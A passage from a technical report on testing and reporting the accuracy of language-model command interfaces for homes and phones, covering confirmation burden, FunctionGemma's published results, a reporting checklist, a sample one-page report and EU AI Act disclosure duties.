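| Schedules, rules and new agents | 15/20 | 15/20 | 12/20 |
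| Cost of hosted models | $2.47 | $0.70 | $0.00 |

The difference of one direct command is too small to favour hosted models. The 95% Wilson interval for 25 correct out of 26 is 81% to 99%. A household that gives 30 such commands a day could therefore see anywhere from one failure every five days to nearly six a day. The results for schedules and rules are worse, and most users would notice a system that gets a quarter of them wrong.

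Kasnesis and colleagues also report totals that exclude three cases affected by limitations outside the models, such as a bug in the framework. Excluding them is fair when comparing models, but a usability test should keep them, because the user's rule doesn't work whichever component is at fault.

The trial covered one home. One rater made all the judgements, knowing which set-up was running, and might unconsciously have judged one set-up more leniently, although the criteria leave fairly little room for this. Kasnesis and colleagues acknowledge both limits and have released the judgements so that others can check them.

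The criteria leave out response time, which matters for efficiency. In the offline test, Gemma4 12B, the local model that did best on device commands, took 14.0 seconds on average to choose an action, compared with 3.2 seconds for Claude Sonnet 5. Within 14 seconds, many people would have operated the device by hand or repeated the command.

### How many questions a day?

A system's *confirmation burden* is the number of questions it asks in a day:

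questions per day = commands per day × share of commands on which it asks

If a household gives 30 commands a day and the system asks about 12% of them, the household has to answer 3.6 questions a day, or about 25 a week. Whether that is too many depends on how many wrong actions the questions prevent. If one in three prevents a wrong action, as in Brom's test of Jev on Portuguese commands, that is 1.2 wrong actions a day. If only one in 30 does, that is fewer than one a week, and most people would probably prefer an occasional mistake, such as switching the wrong lamp, to answering that many questions.

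The integrator can treat the 3.6 questions as a daily limit. If the household unlocks the front door by voice twice a day and the system always asks, that leaves 1.6 questions for the other 28 commands, so the system can ask about only 5.7% of those.

A confirmation question can also fail when the system has guessed correctly. When Skantze's system asked users to confirm a correct guess, they didn't do so 33% of the time, and the system then treated the guess as wrong. At that rate, these questions would leave up to 1.2 wanted commands a day undone. Skantze's prompts were unusually terse, so the rate is probably lower for a modern product, but the tester should count unanswered questions.

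### Usability criteria

An integrator can measure the following in a trial that runs for several weeks in several homes, with at least two raters who don't know which version they are judging. Averages can hide a home that gets ten questions a day, so the results should include the worst-affected homes.

| Criterion | Unit | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Completed commands | % of supported requests | Raters compare the log with what the user asked for |
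| Unwanted actions, by class | Per home per week for lamps, per year for locks | Raters review every state change in the log, including those after background speech |
| Errors that users miss | % of unwanted actions not reversed within an hour | Match each unwanted action with a later correction by voice, app or switch |
| Effort to correct | Seconds, and number of steps | Time people as they undo staged errors of each class |
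| Confirmation burden | Questions per home per day | Count questions in the log |
| Useful questions | % of questions that prevented a wrong action | Compare the proposed action with the user's answer |
| Unanswered questions | % of questions | Count questions that end without a reply |
| Repeated effort | % of supported requests | Count requests that the user repeats or carries out by hand within a minute |
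| Response time | Seconds, median and slowest 5% | Time from the end of the request to the effect |
| True replies | % of replies | Raters compare each reply with the log |
| Satisfaction | Average on a seven-point scale | Survey users after at least two weeks of use |
| Continued use | % change in requests per home | Compare the last week of the trial with the first |

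## What to report and how to decide on adoption

In December 2025, Google released FunctionGemma, a language model with 270 million parameters that turns requests into function calls and is small enough to run on a phone. Google's announcement, *FunctionGemma* (2025), reports that fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy on the Mobile Actions test from 58% to 85%, and describes this as a path to "production-grade performance". An integrator deciding whether to use the model needs to know what that 85% covers.

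### What Google disclosed about FunctionGemma

Mobile Actions has seven functions: turning the flashlight on, turning it off, creating a contact, creating a calendar event, sending an email, showing a place on the map and opening the Wi-Fi settings. According to Google's tuning guide, *Fine-tune FunctionGemma 270M for Mobile Actions*, each example consists of the available functions, the date and time, a request and the expected response.

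*Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (Rezagholizadeh and Samiee, 2026) sorts its 961 test items by the function the model should call first, and every item has one. The test therefore can't measure invented actions, and a model that never abstained could score 100%.

The model card, which Unsloth's *functiongemma-270m-it* reproduces, reports that the model correctly made no call on 73.7% of the Berkeley leaderboard's irrelevance items, which are requests that no function fits. It therefore made a call on about a quarter of them. However, this is the score before fine-tuning, and Google says the model is meant to be fine-tuned. Training on examples that all contain a call could easily make the model more likely to call a function when none fits.

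| What an integrator needs | What Google published | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on supported requests | 85% after fine-tuning | An interval, and results for each action |
| Behaviour on unsupported requests | 73.7% correct before fine-tuning | The same figure after fine-tuning |
| A threshold for abstaining | Nothing | A confidence score and a test of it |
| Speed | 0.3 seconds to the first token on a Samsung S25 Ultra | The time until the phone acts |
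| Means of repeating the test | Model, dataset and training recipe | A ready-made way to rerun the leaderboard tests |

Google also suggests using FunctionGemma for common commands and sending harder ones to a larger model. Without a threshold, the integrator would have to work out how to recognise a hard command.

The last row needs explaining. Filip_Fan asked on Google's developer forum how to reproduce the leaderboard scores, in a post titled *Inquiry regarding the evaluation setup for FunctionGemma on BFCL benchmark*. The reply was that it takes a custom adapter and a specific prompt template, and that the adapter has no official public version.

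Google's later posts add little about errors. Ji (2026), in *A Guide to Fine-Tuning FunctionGemma*, shows the training loss falling and gives an example of a correct call, but reports no error rate after tuning. Zheng, Ferev and Law (2026), in *On-Device Function Calling in Google AI Edge Gallery*, announce a tool that measures the model's speed on the user's own phone. Ji ends the tuning guide by inviting developers to try a few commands in the app, which is a sensible start but can't establish an error rate.

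Still, Google deserves credit for releasing the model and the data, which let others test them. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee ran the released fine-tuned model on the 961 items and got 90.3%, with scores by function ranging from 74.3% for maps to 97.8% for turning the flashlight off. Their score for the untuned model, 58.8%, matches Google's. The five-point gap between their score and Google's for the tuned model is too large to be chance if both used the same items. It may come from a different training run or from compression, since they tested the uncompressed model and the phone version stores its numbers at lower precision.

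The choice of measure changes the headline figure even more. Google DeepMind's *FunctionGemma* page describes the rise from 58% to 85% as a 47% improvement, which is correct in relative terms. Featherless, which hosts the tuned model, advertises "99.67% token-level accuracy" in *FunctionGemma_270M_Mobile_Actions* (2025). If each token in a 30-token call independently had that chance of being right, the whole call would be right about 91% of the time.

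The most useful result for an integrator comes from a test on a different list of functions. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee used a language model to generate about 9,500 examples for 15 phone actions, such as sending a text message and changing the screen brightness, and held back 965 for testing. The tuned model got 17.2% of these right, while the untuned model got 29.3%. The tuned model turned on a flashlight 95.3% of the time when the function was called `turn_on_flashlight`, but only 6.8% of the time when it was called `turnOn_light`. About a third of the new requests ask for several actions, which makes them harder, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the untuned model got all 52 of the requests that began with `turnOff_light` right and the tuned model got only 28.8% of them.

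### A checklist from 28 papers

Researchers' reports have gaps too. Tang and Zheng read 28 papers on typed decision models that appeared between 19 and 24 September 2026, within nine days of Jev's release. They turned the weaknesses they found into a 14-item checklist and scored the 27 papers that evaluate a model on nine of the items. They couldn't judge the other five items reliably from the text.

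| What to report | Papers that did | Use for a command interface |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with an ordinary language model's label probabilities | 5 of 26 | If the seller credits the model type for its accuracy |
| Comparison with a cheap language model that also hands over unsure cases | 1 of 5 | If the product hands requests over |
| Comparison with a model trained for the task | 7 of 13 | Yes, or with fixed rules |
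| Spread of scores between models | not scored | Yes |
| Whether decisions change when requests are repeated, reordered or reworded | 17 of 26 | Yes |
| Effect of renaming the options | 1 of 27 | Yes, for functions and devices |
| Source of the data and answers | not scored | Yes |
| Exact model version and test date | not scored | Yes, with the prompt and action list |
| Confidence intervals or significance tests | 15 of 27 | Yes |
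| Choices made after seeing the results | not scored | Yes |
| Calibration | 13 of 17 | If the product uses a confidence score |
| Accuracy of the most confident answers, by task | not scored | If the product uses a confidence score |
| Thresholds set on separate data or in advance | 7 of 7 | If the product uses a threshold |
| Latency with and without stored answers | 3 of 20 | Yes |

The denominators leave out papers where an item didn't apply or was unclear. This makes the row on thresholds look better than it should, because three more papers used thresholds but Tang and Zheng couldn't tell how the researchers had set them.

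Only one paper tested renaming options, and the effect was large. Swapping the names "yes" and "no" between two definitions lowered Jev's AUROC from 0.815 to 0.581, not far above chance. The flashlight results suggest that function names can matter as much, so an integrator should rename a few functions and rerun the test.

These counts describe a rushed first week. Most of the papers tested the same version of one hosted model, and many may change before publication. The search could also miss work that used other terms. Tang and Zheng used language models to help extract the data, though a second check of the numbers led to only two factual corrections. The counts are therefore weak evidence about how researchers usually report such tests. The checklist depends less on them, because most of its items come from specific problems that could occur again.

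The checklist is for decisions in general, so it has no item on what a model does when none of its options is right. For a command interface, the report also needs:

- the invented-action rate, by kind of unsupported request;
- errors by type of action, so that a wrong lamp and an unlocked door don't count equally;
- a comparison of the execution log with the reply;
- scores for whole commands as well as single choices. If a command takes three choices and each is right 97% of the time, independently of the others, the whole command is right only 91% of the time.

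The report should also state the scoring rule. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's tuned model scored 76.5% on the new actions when every argument had to match, and 100% when they allowed omissions that the phone's software could fill in. One allowed omission was the setting that determines whether the phone dials a number directly or opens the dial pad. The more lenient score is closer to what users experience, but a tester should check what the software fills in before accepting that score for phone calls.

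### A one-page report

The form below is filled in for an invented home controller, tested on the held-back half of the 600-command sample. The ranges in brackets are 95% Wilson intervals.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Version 4.2, compressed model file, prompt of 3 November 2026 |
| Action list | 31 devices: lights, music, heating, front-door lock |
| Limits set in advance | At least 95% of actions on supported requests right; at most 5% of unsupported requests acted on; no unlocking without a PIN |
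| Sample | 300 typed commands: 120 supported, 115 unsupported, 35 underspecified, 15 ordinary talk, 15 partly supported |
| Unsupported requests | 35 absent device, 30 near-miss name, 25 absent capability, 15 value out of range, 10 unrelated topic |
| Source | 70 supported commands from logs, the rest written by testers; two people labelled each one |
| Correct actions | 105/120 = 87.5% (80.4–92.3%) |
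| Wrong actions | 3/120 = 2.5% (0.9–7.1%) |
| Over-abstention | 12/120 = 10.0% (5.8–16.7%) |
| Invented actions | 4/115 = 3.5% (1.4–8.6%) |
| Acted on an underspecified request | 4/35 = 11.4% (4.5–26.0%) |
| Acted on ordinary talk | 0/15 = 0% (0–20.4%) |
| Partly supported, both parts handled correctly | 12/15 = 80.0% (54.8–93.0%) |
| Repeats | In three runs, 7 of the 115 unsupported requests led to an action at least once |
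| Wrong and invented actions by class | Lights and music 5; heating 2; front door 0 in 24 requests about the lock (0–13.8%) |
| Threshold | 0.92 on the product of the option probabilities, set with Learn then Test on the development half plus 400 supported commands from logs |
| Coverage of supported requests | 108/120 = 90.0% (83.3–94.2%) |
| Selective risk on supported requests | 3/108 = 2.8% (0.9–7.9%) |
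| Expected per week in a home with 30 requests a day, 10% unsupported | 4.7 wrong actions, 0.7 invented actions, 19 needless questions or refusals |
| Latency | Median 1.6 seconds from request to effect; slowest 5% over 3.4 seconds |
| Known failures | Sets the living-room thermostat when asked for the missing bedroom air conditioner |
| Not tested | Speech, background sound, rules that run later, languages other than English |
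| Decision | Release to 20 homes with the lock disabled |

The observed rates are within both numerical limits, but the intervals extend beyond them. The test doesn't rule out that 7.9% of actions on supported requests are wrong, or that the system acts on 8.6% of unsupported ones. The threshold did pass Learn then Test on separate commands, which is better evidence that it meets the limits. Together, these results justify a small release but not a full one.

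The lock stays disabled because 24 requests without an error are weak evidence that the system can operate it safely. The 19 needless questions or refusals a week may be a bigger problem for the household than the invented actions.

The "Not tested" field is the easiest to leave out and one of the most useful. Someone who saw "rules that run later" listed there would know to try such a rule, and might catch a failure like Claude Sonnet 5's with the missing door sensor.

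### From test to release

An integrator can move from the seller's figures to a full release in six steps, stopping at any step where the system fails to meet a limit.

1. Set the limits for each class of action before seeing any results, and record who set them. Tang and Zheng found at least seven papers whose authors chose a design, measure or threshold after seeing how it performed. In one of them, a series of redesigns raised the main correlation from 0.576 to 0.797. Changing the design is normal during development, but the final figure then has to come from new data.

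2. Rerun the test on the product's own action list. Use the exact model file and prompt that will ship, including any compression, and measure the time until the action takes effect. Google's card gives 0.3 seconds to the first token, but in Rezagholizadeh and Samiee's informal trials of their own app on an older phone, a command took about 13 seconds. The model needed about nine of those seconds to choose the call, and the rest went on executing it and writing a reply.

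3. Run a trial without execution. The new system receives real requests and logs what it would do, while the existing controls do the work. In 50 homes that each make 30 requests a day, with 10% unsupported, this collects about 150 unsupported requests a day. People still have to label the requests to find them. The trial should run for at least a couple of weeks, because a household's requests on one day resemble those on the next. It can't measure how users respond to the system's questions or mistakes, since they never see them.

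4. Release it to a few homes, starting with actions that are easy to undo. Decide in advance what will end the trial, such as a single unlocking that nobody asked for, and name someone who can switch the system off. Rezagholizadeh and Samiee recommend asking for confirmation before calls, texts, emails and opening apps. That seems right for the first three but excessive for opening an app, which the user can close in a second.

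5. Monitor the release by auditing a random sample of actions, along with every action that a user reverses. Check whether the share of unsupported requests is still what the threshold was designed for.

6. Retest after any change of model, prompt or devices. First run the old version twice, because some systems give different answers to the same request. One of the studies that Tang and Zheng reviewed found that 4 of 510 Jev labels changed on an identical repeat, or 0.8%. If an update changes 1% of decisions, the update may have had almost no effect.

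Step 6 is awkward in homes because the action list changes whenever someone adds a device such as a lamp, and nobody can label a new test each time. But the software can generate a few minimal pairs from the new list and test them without carrying out any actions. For example, it can test a command for the new lamp once with the lamp on the list and once with it removed.

### What the logs can miss

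Logs are the best record of what a system did, but they leave out several kinds of failure. If the device misses its wake word, the log may have no entry. If the recogniser mishears the name of a device, the log shows a correct response to the wrong words, and nobody can discover the error without the recording. Deleting recordings quickly is good for privacy but removes that evidence.

A log entry may also record a command that had no effect. The system can report that a lamp is on when its bulb has failed, or that a message went out when the phone had no signal. One action can also trigger others. For example, switching to "away" mode might start an older automation that turns the heating off, but the command interface's log would show only the mode change.

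Users' behaviour is even harder to interpret. If nobody reversed a command, the system may have carried it out correctly, or nobody may have noticed the mistake. A fall in unsupported requests could mean that the system has improved, or that people have given up asking. Short interviews help, as do visits where a tester compares the log with the state of the house. Staged errors can show how many mistakes people notice.

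### Where the law requires accuracy figures

In the European Union, disclosing accuracy will be a legal duty for high-risk AI systems. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions for use must state the expected level of accuracy, the metrics used, and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for specific groups of people. Article 15 sets out the requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

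These duties haven't started yet. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) lists the current start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the original dates. It attributes the postponement partly to delays in preparing technical standards.

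Most home and phone assistants will probably fall outside these rules. A system can count as high-risk by being a safety component of a regulated product, but according to the amending regulation, a system intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience does not perform a safety function. A voice interface that switches lamps therefore wouldn't qualify on that ground, while one intended to prevent injuries from a medical device might. An integrator also needs to check who must supply the information, because the Act places that duty on the provider, and a company that sells a product under its own name may be the provider even if another company built the model.

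Article 13 doesn't specify which accuracy metrics to use, so a single accuracy figure for a mixed set of requests may comply. The coming standards may settle this. Until then, an integrator who wants the invented-action rate should require it in the contract.

### The smallest useful report

A reasonable objection is that few people read long reports. The form above has more than 20 rows, so a product manager comparing six models would have to read more than 120. A seller could also hide a high invented-action rate in the middle of a long table. The AI Act requires instructions that are "concise" and "complete", which is hard to do in one document.

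Tang and Zheng also propose a shorter version of their checklist: the model version and date, the difficulty of the test, two simple comparisons, intervals from repeated runs, calibration on held-back data and, where it applies, a threshold tested on a new workload. That suits researchers who are comparing models. But someone deciding whether to let a model act needs different information, which fits in five lines:

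1. The model version, prompt and action list in the test.
2. The wrong-action and over-abstention rates on supported requests, with counts.
3. The invented-action rate on requests close to supported ones, with counts.
4. The most harmful unwanted action in the test.
5. What the test left out.

The counts let the reader work out the intervals. The second and third lines must be reported together because a useless system can score perfectly on either one alone.

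For a product that controls only lamps and music, these five lines are probably enough to choose a model for a trial. For locks, payments or messages, the integrator also needs results by action class and evidence that the threshold holds, so the full form should be available along with the short one. Google's card for FunctionGemma already has ten rows of leaderboard scores. One more row could give the tuned model's irrelevance score, from which an integrator would learn more about unsupported requests than from the 85%.
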